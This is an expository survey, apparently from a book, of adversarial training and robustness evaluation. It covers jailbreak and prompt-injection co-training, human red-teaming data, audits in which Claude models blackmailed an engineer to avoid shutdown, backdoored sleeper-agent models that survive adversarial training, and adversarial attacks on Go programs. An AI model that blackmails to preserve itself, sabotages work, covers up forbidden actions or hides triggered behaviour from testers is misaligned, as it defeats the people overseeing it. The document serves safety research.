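Wang and colleagues also saved attackers and defenders at different stages of training and ran every attacker against every defender on 100 seeds not used in training. Later attackers did better against every defender, and later defenders did better against every attacker, so there was no sign of the cycling that can spoil co-training. The final attacker succeeded 92.6% of the time against the original defender and 49.8% against the final one.

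That last figure is far above the 17.8% on Agent-SafetyBench, so a developer who looked only at the benchmark would greatly underestimate the risk. All the attackers in this comparison come from the same training run, and a new one trained against the finished defender might succeed even more often. Co-training raised the attacker's success rate against Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model it had never trained against, from 43.7% to 80.7%, so the final attacker had learned more than the weaknesses of one opponent.

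*CODEL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison for indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads while working, such as a message or a web page. The attacker is a search program that uses a language model to propose attacks and records which kinds still get past the current defender. When the researchers replaced it with a fixed set of attacks, their success rate fell from 40.4% to 4.5% within three rounds and eventually to zero, which left the defender little to learn from. In the final evaluation on AgentDojo, 9.7% of attacks succeeded against the defender trained on the fixed set, compared with 4.2% against the one trained with the adapting search.

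In MAGIC, a defender co-trained with an adapting attacker resisted fewer attacks than one trained against a fixed attacker, but it answered more harmless requests. On WildJailbreak, a large set of disguised harmful requests, attacks succeeded 19.8% of the time against the co-trained defender and 12.7% against the other. On XSTest, which contains harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the co-trained defender answered 94.5% and the other 81.2%. A third defender, trained on plain harmful requests with no attacker, also had an attack success rate of 12.7%, but it answered only 49.6% of harmless requests written to look suspicious. A comparison based on attack success alone would have ranked both simpler methods above co-training.

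### Does the defence carry over to unfamiliar attacks?

In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that protection carried over unevenly. In their method, AdvGRPO, the attacker first trains alone, then takes turns with the defender, each learning for ten steps at a time. The researchers used the same defender as earlier work, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and compared their results with published figures for Self-RedTeam and AdvGame. The first four results columns show attack success rates. HarmBench and WildGuardTest are standard safety tests, and DAN is a collection of jailbreak prompts that had circulated among users.

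| Training | HarmBench (%) | WildJailbreak (%) | DAN (%) | WildGuardTest (%) | Harmless XSTest requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 18.8 | 85.9 | 39.3 | 23.7 | 95.6 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.6 | 22.0 | 82.8 |
| AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 1.2 | 81.2 |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1 | 31.7 | 25.7 | 2.0 | 95.6 |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7 | 21.2 | 24.0 | 1.7 | 93.6 |

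With the larger attacker, AdvGRPO cut attack success on HarmBench from 18.8% to 4.7%. Attack success fell less on DAN, from 39.3% to 24.0%, where the prompts are unlike those the attacker wrote. Using the larger attacker instead of the smaller one clearly helped on HarmBench and WildJailbreak but made little difference on DAN. AdvGame was safer than AdvGRPO on DAN and WildJailbreak but refused many more of the harmless XSTest requests.

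Giving the attacker a head start in training also helped the defender. If both models start untrained, the defender soon dominates, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering strong ones. Over three random seeds, removing the head start raised average attack success on DAN from 22.9% to 29.4%.

Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the weak result on DAN may have arisen because the attacker's strategies narrowed during training. The attacker came to use one kind of disguise and varied little except the wording. GRPO reinforces methods that already work and does not reward finding new ones. The researchers therefore kept the version of the defender from when the attacker's reward levelled off, because further training risked overfitting the defender to the attacker's few strategies.

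They also tried two ways of restoring variety. An entropy bonus, which had made the maze designs in PAIRED more varied, increased the average distance between attacks on the same request from 0.30 to 0.34 but lowered the attacks' success rate from 83.9% to 73.4%. The second method adjusted the updates to keep the entropy steady and changed neither figure much. Both methods act on the choice of individual words, and an attacker can choose different words while following the same plan. Bullwinkel and colleagues propose rewarding new strategies directly but have not yet tested this.

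### Measuring how far the attacker narrows

Tava, who also works at Microsoft, set out to reproduce the narrowing with a different defender and a variety measure chosen in advance. At each measurement, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful behaviours. A separate network turned every attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar attacks lie close together. Tava then computed

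variety retained = Σ d(b) for the trained attacker / Σ d(b) for the untrained attacker

where d(b) is the average distance between all pairs of attacks on behaviour b, and the sums run over the behaviours. A value of 1 means that the attacks are as spread out as before training. Comparing attacks only within a behaviour matters, because attacks on different behaviours would look varied even if the attacker disguised them all in the same way.

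After 12 rounds of co-training, variety had fallen to 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 in the three runs. The decline wasn't steady, and in two runs variety first rose well above its starting value. Over the same 12 rounds, the attacker's first-attempt success rate against the original defender rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. A separate automatic classification of the successful attacks also showed declining variety, with one family of strategies accounting for 14% of them in the first three updates and 63% in the last three.

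Part of the measured decline comes from the attacks growing longer during training, since longer attacks tended to lie closer together even before training. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the values were 0.68 to 0.72, with wider margins of error. The measure also doesn't count strategies, so two rewordings of the same strategy still add some distance.

Tava's experiment can't establish whether co-training causes the narrowing, because it had no comparison with a fixed defender. Liu and colleagues made that comparison and found that attacks converged on a few themes when only the attacker learned, while attacks from self-play were 17.8% more varied. An attacker may therefore narrow less against a changing defender but still lose variety during training. Tava also ended training partly because of interim results, so the reported margins of error are somewhat too small.

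Neither study shows that a narrow attacker produces a defender that transfers badly. Showing this would require training similar defenders against attackers whose attacks vary to different degrees, then testing all the defenders on the same unfamiliar attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their remedies only on attackers and did not train a defender against them, and Tava did not score the held-out tests. Pahwa and colleagues' experiment with populations of attackers comes closer, but it removed two variety measures at once and found only a slight loss of accuracy.

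### Evidence of wider transfer

MAGIC fits the idea that variety helps. Before co-training, its attacker learned from examples of 20 different rewriting strategies. Wen and colleagues report that attack success on DAN fell from 32.7% to 4.3% on the same 7-billion-parameter model. The judge for this test was the model that had supplied the training rewards, so the defender may have learned to exploit its errors. They then used a different judge to test five published attack methods not used in training. Success fell for all five, most sharply from 43.9% to 11.3% and least from 75.0% to 54.7%. The defender was still highly vulnerable to attacks that build up over several turns of conversation. At least one of ten attempts succeeded for 85.4% of harmful requests, compared with 94.9% before training.

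Yang and colleagues report the most favourable transfer for agents that use tools. They first show that defences built for familiar attacks can be fragile. They rewrote 48 AgentDojo attacks by hand so that the agent would go wrong later and less abruptly, without changing the attacker's goal. The attacks' success rates against three existing defences rose from 6.2% to 20.8%, from 8.3% to 54.2% and from 14.6% to 33.3%. They therefore search for attacks that take effect late as well as attacks that succeed.

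They then tested their defender, without further training, on two suites that adapt their attacks to each defence. On AutoDojo, 8.1% of attacks succeeded, compared with 18.9% for the best alternative. On ASPI, the figures were 12.4% and 17.5%. Their defender also had the lowest attack success on LatentDojo, a set of delayed attacks, however long the delay.

These tests partly overlap with training. AutoDojo and ASPI both build on AgentDojo, which also supplied the training tasks, so the attacks were new but the kinds of task were familiar. LatentDojo's attacks were also new, but the researchers' own search program found them against a frozen defender, so they came from the same kind of adversary as in training. The two adaptive suites are therefore the stronger evidence, and they support transfer to new attacks on familiar kinds of task.

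### Whether larger models transfer better

All the co-trained defenders in these studies have 14 billion parameters or fewer, which is small by current standards. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, examined how robustness changes with model size. They tested language models with up to 14 billion parameters, mostly adapted to classify text, for instance as spam, because even a model with 7.6 million parameters can do this well. The main attack was a search program that adds a short string of characters to the text to make the model misclassify it.

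Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On the spam task, one model was easier to attack than another with one-fiftieth as many parameters. In each round of adversarial training, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model, added 200 new attacked texts to a growing pool, and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary texts. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds. Larger models reached a given level of robustness in fewer rounds but used more computing power.

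How well this robustness transferred depended on how the attack changed. Training on the strong search attack also protected models of every size against a weaker one. Training on random strings gave small models some protection against the strong attack but helped larger models less. During training, the added string always came at the end of the text. When Howe and colleagues moved it to nine tenths of the way through, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When they moved it to the beginning, no model was reliably protected. Larger models could therefore resist a wider range of attacks after training, but only attacks fairly close to the familiar ones.

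They also compared the computing power needed for attack and defence. At every model size they studied, when a developer doubled the computing power used for adversarial training, the attacker needed more to keep the same 2% success rate, but less than twice as much. The attacker therefore gained if both sides doubled their computing power. This advantage shrank as models grew, and if that trend continues, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more computing power than defending it. That forecast is extrapolated from small classifiers facing a familiar attack. The attacker had a larger advantage with new kinds of attack.

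## Training on failures found by people and by audits

People can think of attacks that a search program would never try, so developers also pay testers to look for failures and train the agent on what they find. They also train it on failures found by audits, which put the agent in staged situations to see whether it misbehaves. Both methods find far fewer failures than automated search, so training on these failures is worthwhile only if what the agent learns applies beyond the cases collected.

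### Questions written to fool a model

*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) tested this with a randomised experiment. The task was to read a passage and pick out the words that answer a question. One group of crowdworkers wrote questions to fool the language model BERT, and a second group wrote questions to fool another model, ELECTRA. Both groups earned a bonus for each question their model got wrong. A third group wrote questions with no model to fool. All three groups worked from the same passages, the openings of Wikipedia articles, and together wrote more than 150,000 questions.

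The researchers then built three training sets of equal size. For each passage, the first set included the questions that had fooled the model, the second included the same number of random questions from the same group of workers, and the third included the same number from the workers who had no model. The table shows results for a third model, RoBERTa, trained on the questions collected with BERT as the target. Scores are the percentage of answers that were exactly right, averaged over the test sets.

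| Training questions | Four adversarially written test sets (%) | Eleven other test sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Those that fooled BERT | 33.1 | 38.3 |
| Random ones from workers trying to fool BERT | 34.7 | 43.0 |
| Random ones from workers with no model | 24.3 | 45.7 |

Training on adversarial questions raised scores by about ten points on other adversarial questions, including some that workers had written to fool different models, but lowered scores on ordinary questions. Training only on the questions that had fooled BERT made this loss larger without helping on the adversarial tests, so developers who discard testers' unsuccessful attempts may be losing useful training data.

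The loss probably occurs because the workers asked fewer questions about some subjects. In held-out samples of 1,130 questions, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 of those that fooled BERT. Kaushik and colleagues suspect that BERT was good at dates, so workers trying to earn the bonus moved on to other subjects. Their questions therefore give a model little training on dates. Adding the 23,100 questions that BERT had originally trained on halved the gap between the last two rows on ordinary tests, from 2.6 points to 1.3.

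### One round or twenty

In that experiment, the workers attacked a model that never changed. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when the model keeps learning from the attacks. The model had to judge whether a sentence follows from a paragraph, and the researchers used only ten paragraphs to make many rounds affordable. In each of 20 rounds, one group of workers wrote 550 sentences with no model to fool, another wrote 550 to fool a fixed model, and a third wrote 550 to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round.

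Researchers wrote the test set, almost 1,000 new sentences about the same paragraphs, without trying to fool a model. For the first four rounds, training on ordinary sentences gave the best results. After 20 rounds, the model trained on attacks against the changing opponent made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary sentences, and the model trained on attacks against the fixed opponent came in between. The best of these models reached 84.4% accuracy, compared with 93.2% for people. Attacks against the changing opponent also helped a different model, ALBERT, which scored 85.8% after training on them and 83.1% after training on ordinary sentences.

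Workers fooled the fixed model about as often in the last round as in the first, so they could keep using the same tricks. The changing model became harder to fool, and the workers facing it wrote more varied and more grammatically complex sentences.

Even 20 rounds did not improve the model's judgement of other texts. On HANS and MNLI, two standard collections of sentence pairs, all three trained models did about as well as the model they had started from. The gain on the ten paragraphs may have depended on covering them thoroughly, since each had about 700 training sentences by the end, compared with only about three questions per passage in Kaushik and colleagues' training sets. Wallace and colleagues hope that covering many more paragraphs just as densely would produce a general skill. That would be expensive, and an adversarial sentence already cost about twice as much to collect as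 an ordinary one.

### Looking for rare failures

For some agents, a single failure could be catastrophic, so average accuracy is a poor guide. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) studies a harmless version of this problem. A language model adds one sentence to a short story excerpt, and a classifier is meant to block the sentence if it introduces an injury to a character. Any injury the classifier misses counts as a failure.

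After training the classifier on ordinary stories, they attacked it in three ways and added the successful attacks to the training data each time:

1. Contractors wrote stories by hand that contained an injury the classifier missed.
2. The language model GPT-3 paraphrased those stories, and the researchers kept the versions that still got through.
3. Contractors rewrote stories with a tool that highlighted the words that mattered most to the classifier and suggested replacements that would lower its estimate of an injury.

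After this training, the average time contractors needed to find a failure rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. In a random sample of 100,033 story continuations, 2,447 contained an injury. The classifier missed two of these before the training and two after it.

The random sample is too small to show whether adversarial training made ordinary failures rarer, because even halving the rate would have changed the expected count only from two to one. Most of the reliability on random stories came from a very strict threshold. The classifier blocked any sentence it gave more than about a 0.2% chance of containing an injury, so it also blocked about a quarter of the harmless ones. Human raters still found the remaining stories about as good as unfiltered ones.

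The extra search time is evidence of progress, but only against contractors using these methods. Most of the stories that defeated the final classifier also defeated the earlier versions, so adversarial training had left old weaknesses in place rather than creating new ones.

A few months later, Redwood Research, which ran the project, published a follow-up saying its original announcement had been too positive. It suspected that much of the gain came from the classifier learning to spot telltale signs of the contractors' stories and becoming suspicious only of stories that had them. One of the researchers then took about 40 minutes, using the tool, to come up with a story in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave the story a 0.10% chance of containing an injury.

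Redwood Research gives several possible reasons for the weak result. It told contractors to get the classifier's estimate as low as possible, which led them to write borderline injuries and left few blatant ones in the training data. The researchers also updated the classifier only once while contractors were using the tool, and many contractors found a simple trick and repeated it. The results of Wallace and colleagues support more frequent updates, at least for test cases close to the training data. The classifier was also too small to learn much from the attacks. At an ordinary threshold of 50%, it still judged more than 99% of held-out tool-assisted stories to be harmless, although most contained injuries. The project is therefore weak evidence against adversarial training in general, as Redwood Research argues.

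### Training on what an audit found

Audits of language-model agents raise the same problem with more serious behaviour. In 2025, Anthropic published tests in which an agent working for a fictional company learned that an engineer was planning to shut it down and was having an affair. Some agents threatened to reveal the affair. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that the company's Claude Opus 4 model used blackmail in up to 96% of runs.

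*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to train this behaviour away. Most of the experiments used two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, or their base models. Both had finished pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, before the tests became public, so pretraining could not have taught them to recognise the tests. The main measure was the average rate of misbehaviour in three honeypots, scenarios that tempt the agent to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime.

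The researchers first had Claude generate many honeypots similar to those in the test, ran the model on them, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which it did not misbehave. Training on these lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. The researchers then collected new transcripts with an added instruction, for example to be open about uncertainty and to respect human decisions, and removed the instruction before training. In these transcripts the model explained why it was declining, and training on them lowered the rate to about 3%. Nearly tripling the data lowered it to about 1%.

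Their second method gave the dilemma to the user instead of the agent. In these conversations, a user who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight asks Claude for advice. For example, a security engineer at a power company asks whether to let automated defences act without human approval more often. Claude gives a considered answer but takes no action. Training on this advice matched the best honeypot result with one twenty-eighth as much text. Kutasov and colleagues describe the result as a reduction to zero, although their comparison of different versions implies a rate of about 1%.

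In a separate automated audit covering many other kinds of misbehaviour, training on honeypots did not reduce misbehaviour, even with the larger dataset, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. The two methods would have seemed equally good if the researchers had looked only at the honeypots. A released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, provides similar evidence. Its training included artificial honeypots, and it almost never committed blackmail in the test, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training did not include them.

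The advice worked because the researchers had prepared the answers carefully. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. Skipping a similar revision of the users' questions raised the rate only to 2%.

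### Documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues think the blackmail came from a gap in earlier safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations in which the model had no tools. In an unfamiliar situation, the model may fall back on what it learned from its pretraining data, which includes many stories about artificial intelligence that end badly. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the agent in the scenario was not named Claude, which suggests that the safety training was partly tied to the name.

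To change those expectations, they trained a base model on invented articles, podcast transcripts and other documents about the constitution, and on fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems, then gave it ordinary chat training. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although none of this material targeted the honeypots. These figures can't be compared directly with the results for advice, because they come from a different starting model and only the blackmail test. Adding about 12,000 stories in which characters handled difficult situations calmly cut misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, but the researchers don't know whether the emphasis on calm mattered or whether any stories about kind AI systems would have worked.

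The improvement also lasted through later training. The researchers prepared four versions of a smaller model, three of which had trained on the documents, and then gave all four further reinforcement learning aimed at preventing harm. The versions that started out better behaved stayed better behaved than the others. In another experiment, the researchers added descriptions of tools to some of the training conversations. The model never needed the tools, but its behaviour in the honeypots improved somewhat faster, perhaps because the conversations looked more like an agent's work.

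The evidence comes from a company testing its own models, most experiments used small or medium-sized models, and the audit covers a finite list of failures. The models also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, so they may have learned about Claude's character without fully adopting it. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test, but acknowledges that its audits can't rule out catastrophic behaviour in other situations.

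More recent evidence from the same company is less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reported that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The May experiments showed that training can carry over to distant tests, but they did not show that it reliably does so in newer models.

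### When training on benchmarks does carry over

Training directly on tests can improve a model's behavior beyond those tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods against ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. Each agent worked on one failure and tried to improve a model's scores on several public benchmarks at once without making it less capable. The best methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had not used, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

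Using several benchmarks may have prevented the narrow learning that Kutasov and colleagues saw, since a trick that works only for the wording of one test would not raise scores on the others. But each method addressed a failure that researchers had already defined and could measure, which is easier than also preventing misbehaviour nobody has thought to test for.

Like adding good examples to the training data, removing bad ones often fails. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied how Google's Gemini models acquired unwanted traits, including blackmail in the same fictional test. The models were trained partly by imitating answers written by another model, the teacher. For certain small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed the tendency to blackmail, but deleting the prompts and their answers did not. The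 tendency could evidently pass from teacher to student through answers that looked harmless, so an auditor who reads the training data may not find the examples that caused it.

### Hidden behaviour

Another danger is that the agent learns to tell the tester's cases from others. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained models to misbehave when a trigger appeared. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports their finding that adversarial training can teach such a model to recognise its trigger more precisely while leaving the hidden behaviour in place. Because the misbehaviour was trained in deliberately, the result shows that this can happen but not how often it happens by accident.

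The mechanism resembles what Redwood Research suspected in its classifier, though the model's error is reversed. The classifier may have learned to be stricter only on stories that looked like attacks. A model with a hidden trigger may learn to behave well on inputs that resemble the trigger but still misbehave on the real one. In both cases, training corrects the model's behavior on the examples testers found, so their tests then make the model look safer than it is.

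Later work offers only partial remedies. Disturbing a network's hidden layers doesn't require knowing the trigger, but in experiments by Casper and colleagues it sometimes entrenched planted behaviours instead of removing them. Lindsey's team is developing ways to monitor a model's internal activations, because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Such monitoring might reveal a hidden behaviour that never appears in an audit, but only if the behaviour is active during monitoring.

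### What separates the lessons that spread

Training on a small set of advice led to better audit results than training on a honeypot set 28 times its size, so the amount of training data doesn't explain which lessons carried over. Using training data that differs from the test isn't enough either, since unrevised advice was just as different from the honeypots and barely helped.

In the studies with human testers, the gains were limited to test cases that shared some feature with the training cases. In the study by Kaushik and colleagues, both sets were written to fool a model. In Wallace and colleagues' study, both were based on the same ten paragraphs, and in Ziegler and colleagues' study, both reflected the contractors' way of working. Retraining the model between rounds forced testers to try new things, which broadened what the model learned, but only within these limits.

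The alignment experiments suggest that an agent can learn more from an explanation than from a correct action alone, because the explanation may apply where the action doesn't. But the model trained on the larger honeypot set, which included explanations, still misbehaved more in the audit than the one trained on advice. The advice may have carried over because it covered more varied situations, because the user faced the dilemma rather than the model, or because Claude had revised the answers against the constitution. Revising the honeypot answers the same way and repeating the audit would show whether the revision was responsible.

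## Testing a trained agent on attacks it has not met

An agent's return against its training adversary is only an upper bound on its worst-case performance, so testers freeze the agent and attack it with other opponents.

### Five opponents in order of severity

| Opponent | What a good result supports | What a bad result shows |
|---|---|---|
| The training adversary | Training had some effect, or the adversary is weak | Training failed, or the adversary picks levels nobody could handle |
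| Adversaries from other training runs | The agent has learned more than one adversary's habits | The agent has overfitted inside the perturbation space |
| A fresh adversary, trained from scratch against the frozen agent | This kind of search finds no weakness within this budget | The agent has a weakness that costs at most this much to find |
| A different type of attack | Robustness extends to this type | Robustness depends on the type of attack |
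| People | These people found no weakness in the time they had | The agent has a weakness that people can find and use |

The order reflects how well each opponent can adapt to this agent. People come last because they can abandon an approach and try something unrelated. But an agent that withstands people may still lose to a search program, so passing a later test doesn't make the earlier ones unnecessary. The agents in *Reinforcement Learning* all lost most of their games to a fresh adversary. They defended themselves when people attacked, but people beat them fairly consistently by staying on the defensive and kicking low at the right moment.

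A new adversary's success rate depends on how long it has trained, so a single measurement is not very informative. The tester should save the adversary at intervals, test each version against the agent, and plot the success rate by training compute. If the curve is still rising when training ends, more training would probably have produced a better attack. If it stays at zero, either the agent is robust or the adversary got stuck during training.

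*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) defines an agent's training-compute robustness as the least compute needed to train an adversary that beats it at a given rate. Testers can only establish upper limits, since an undiscovered attack may need less compute. In a two-player game, the compute used to train the agent itself is one upper limit known in advance, because an identical copy would win half the games.

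In small games, exact calculation can replace the search. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle agents that merely exploit those opponents' flaws. It instead computes every player's best possible reply and measures

exploitability = average over players of [ payoff from the player's best reply − player's current payoff ]

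In the earlier wind game, suppose the robot braces north and the wind comes from the north. The robot earns 10, the most it can, but the adversary could gain 10 by switching to a south wind, so exploitability is (0 + 10)/2 = 5. If the robot takes the careful stance and both winds are equally likely, neither side can gain by switching and exploitability is 0, as it is at every Nash equilibrium. Go and conversation are far too large for this calculation.

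### How overfitting appears in a grid

Suppose a designer trains three agents, each with its own adversary, and then plays every agent against every adversary. All the adversaries have the same powers. The agents' win rates in this invented example are:

| | Adversary 1 (%) | Adversary 2 (%) | Adversary 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 95 | 40 | 40 |
| Agent 2 | 40 | 95 | 40 |
| Agent 3 | 40 | 40 | 95 |

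The agents do far worse against the other two adversaries than against their own, even though each adversary trained to beat its own partner. This means that each agent has learned to handle one adversary's behavior. The swap test on simulated robots found the same pattern. A grid with 70 in every cell would be a better result, although it would rank lower on training scores alone. A small gap isn't enough, however, since agents that win 30% against every adversary show no overfitting but are weak. The adversaries must also come from separate runs, unlike those in AgentSafeEvo's grid, which all came from one.

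Paulus and colleagues tested their defender, AdvGame, against the attacker it was trained alongside and three established attack methods. PAIR and TAP use a language model to write and refine readable prompts, while GCG uses gradients to search for a string of characters. The table shows attack success rates for the version based on Qwen.

| | Own attacker (%) | PAIR (%) | TAP (%) | GCG (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
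| Before training | 55.6 | 45.0 | 48.8 | 61.6 |
| After co-training | 11.3 | 7.2 | 10.0 | 25.3 |

The defender resisted PAIR and TAP at least as well as it resisted the attacker it trained against, so it had learned more than how to counter that attacker. GCG still succeeded a quarter of the time, so the protection carried over less well to attacks that don't resemble ordinary writing.

### Keeping some adversaries for the end

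A training run usually leaves many saved versions of the agent, and the designer has to choose one. An adversary used in this choice is a validation adversary, and the chosen version's score against it is biased upwards. Suppose that 20 versions would each win half their games against some adversary in the long run. If the designer plays 100 games with each, the luckiest version will win about 59, but it will win only about 50 of the next 100.

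Playing more games reduces that error, but it doesn't rule out that the chosen version is better against the validation adversary only because it happens to suit that adversary's habits. If the designer also changes the training method after every disappointing score, the agent gradually adapts to the validation adversary even though it never trains against it.

The designer needs final test adversaries that had no influence on the agent, and should use them only once. If the designer changes the agent because of the result, those adversaries become validation adversaries, and the next version needs new test adversaries.

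### What 300 trials without a failure rule out

Let f be the chance that the agent fails on any one trial. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is then

(1 − f)ⁿ

An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 4.9% chance of completing 300 independent trials without a failure, and a lower chance if it fails more often. If the agent completes all 300 without a failure, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%. For other large numbers of trials, n, with no failures, the limit is roughly 3/n.

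This limit applies only to the distribution that supplied the trials. If a robot falls only in a pattern of gusts that occurs once in a million random winds, 300 random trials will almost certainly miss it, but an adversary that finds the pattern can produce it every time. Even without searching, an opponent who makes 300 independent attempts against an agent that fails 1% of the time has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

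Playing 300 games against one adversary tests that adversary 300 times, but tests the method that produced it only once. If a tester trains ten fresh adversaries and all of them fail, the same formula with n = 10 gives an upper bound of about 26% on the share of such training runs that would succeed, however many games each adversary played.

### How adversaries beat a superhuman Go program

A clean record can be misleading, as an attack on a Go program shows. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing itself, and it searches possible continuations before each move. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits. The adversary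 could query KataGo's neural network but not read its weights, and in games it could only make legal moves.

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It was trained with 0.13% of KataGo's compute and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until it could no longer affect the outcome. Against the patched program, the adversary lost all 1,000 games. By the formula above, a tester could be 95% confident that this adversary would win fewer than 0.3% of its games.

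Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the patched program, and the adversary won all 1,048 games in which KataGo played without search. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

More search helped KataGo only a little. The patched program still lost 95.7% of games at 4,096 visits per move, a level at which the researchers estimate it is much stronger than the best human players. The unpatched program lost 72% of 50 games at ten million visits per move, which would take over an hour per move on good home hardware. Yet the adversary is a poor Go player that amateurs beat.

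One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. He beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time, and won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start. Without further training, the adversary also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. The weakness therefore extended beyond one version of KataGo, and could be exploited without following an exact sequence of moves.

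### Three attempts to repair the weakness

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. The first came from KataGo's developer, who had started a small share of the program's practice games, initially 0.08%, from positions typical of the ring attack. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds of training in which KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the improved KataGo. In these rounds, KataGo played about 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself. For the third, they built a new program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's convolutional network combines information from neighbouring points, and some people suspected this was why it misjudged large rings.

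The table gives the adversaries' win rates. The last column is the defended program's search when it faced the new adversary.

| Defended program | Known adversaries (%) | New adversary | New adversary's wins (%) | Visits per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example positions, December 2023 | 0 | Non-ring attack | 91 | 512 |
| Example positions, December 2023 | 0 | Adapted ring attack | 65 | 4,096 |
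| Example positions, May 2024 | 0–3 | Adapted ring attack | 75 | 4,096 |
| Nine rounds | Under 5 | Last adversary in the series | 59 | 4,096 |
| Nine rounds | Under 5 | Separately trained | 81 | 512 |
| Vision transformer | 2.5 | Adapted ring attack | 78 | 65,536 |

Every defence did well against known attacks and badly against new ones. The losses reflect real mistakes rather than unwinnable positions. An amateur would stop the ring attacks by capturing the small group of enemy stones inside the ring before losing the ring itself.

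The first defence also shows how a test can mislead when it reuses adversaries from training. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from two of the new adversaries to its training. By May, one adversary's win rate had dropped from 91% to 0% and the other's from 65% to 3%. But the May version was still vulnerable. The researchers trained an older ring adversary further against it, and that adversary won 75% of games at 4,096 visits. A tester who reran only the two adversaries used in training would have concluded that the repair had worked.

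Most of the new adversaries began as copies of older ones, so they were not strictly new. Two started instead from an early version that had not yet learned the ring attack. One of these found a different weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. The other, trained against the program from the nine rounds, learned a ring attack again.

Over the nine rounds, each new KataGo beat all earlier adversaries as long as it searched at least 16 visits per move, so it kept its defenses against earlier attacks. The separately trained adversary won only 4% of games when the final program searched 4,096 visits. But the last adversary in the series still won 42% at 65,536 visits. The final program had also become weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66% of games to the original KataGo with equal search.

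All nine adversaries used rings, which differed in size, position and the stones inside. People would hardly notice these differences, but the program had to learn to handle them one at a time. Finding the attacks also took 18 times as much compute as training against them, which limited how many the program could practise on.

The series also shows why an adversary's failure is weak evidence of robustness. The adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did poorly against the programs they trained against, but the adversary from round nine beat all of those programs. The earlier adversaries had probably got stuck in training, and their poor results could have made the programs look repaired.

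### Later evidence from Go

The most promising later result came from a different network design. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, mixed convolutional layers with transformer layers and trained the network on a million games between strong human players. They tested it from 24 openings that already contained a ring, playing each 30 times against the original ring adversary. The adversary won 23.9% of games against the mixed network and 70.4% against a purely convolutional one.

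This is a large improvement against a known adversary, and the mixed network also played better Go in general. But Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against it. The vision transformer in the table above looked even safer, losing 2.5% of games to the original adversary, but an adapted version of that adversary beat it 78% of the time. KataGo has since adopted transformers, and AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports fewer misreadings of complicated fights. Better average play doesn't show whether a new adversary could beat these networks.

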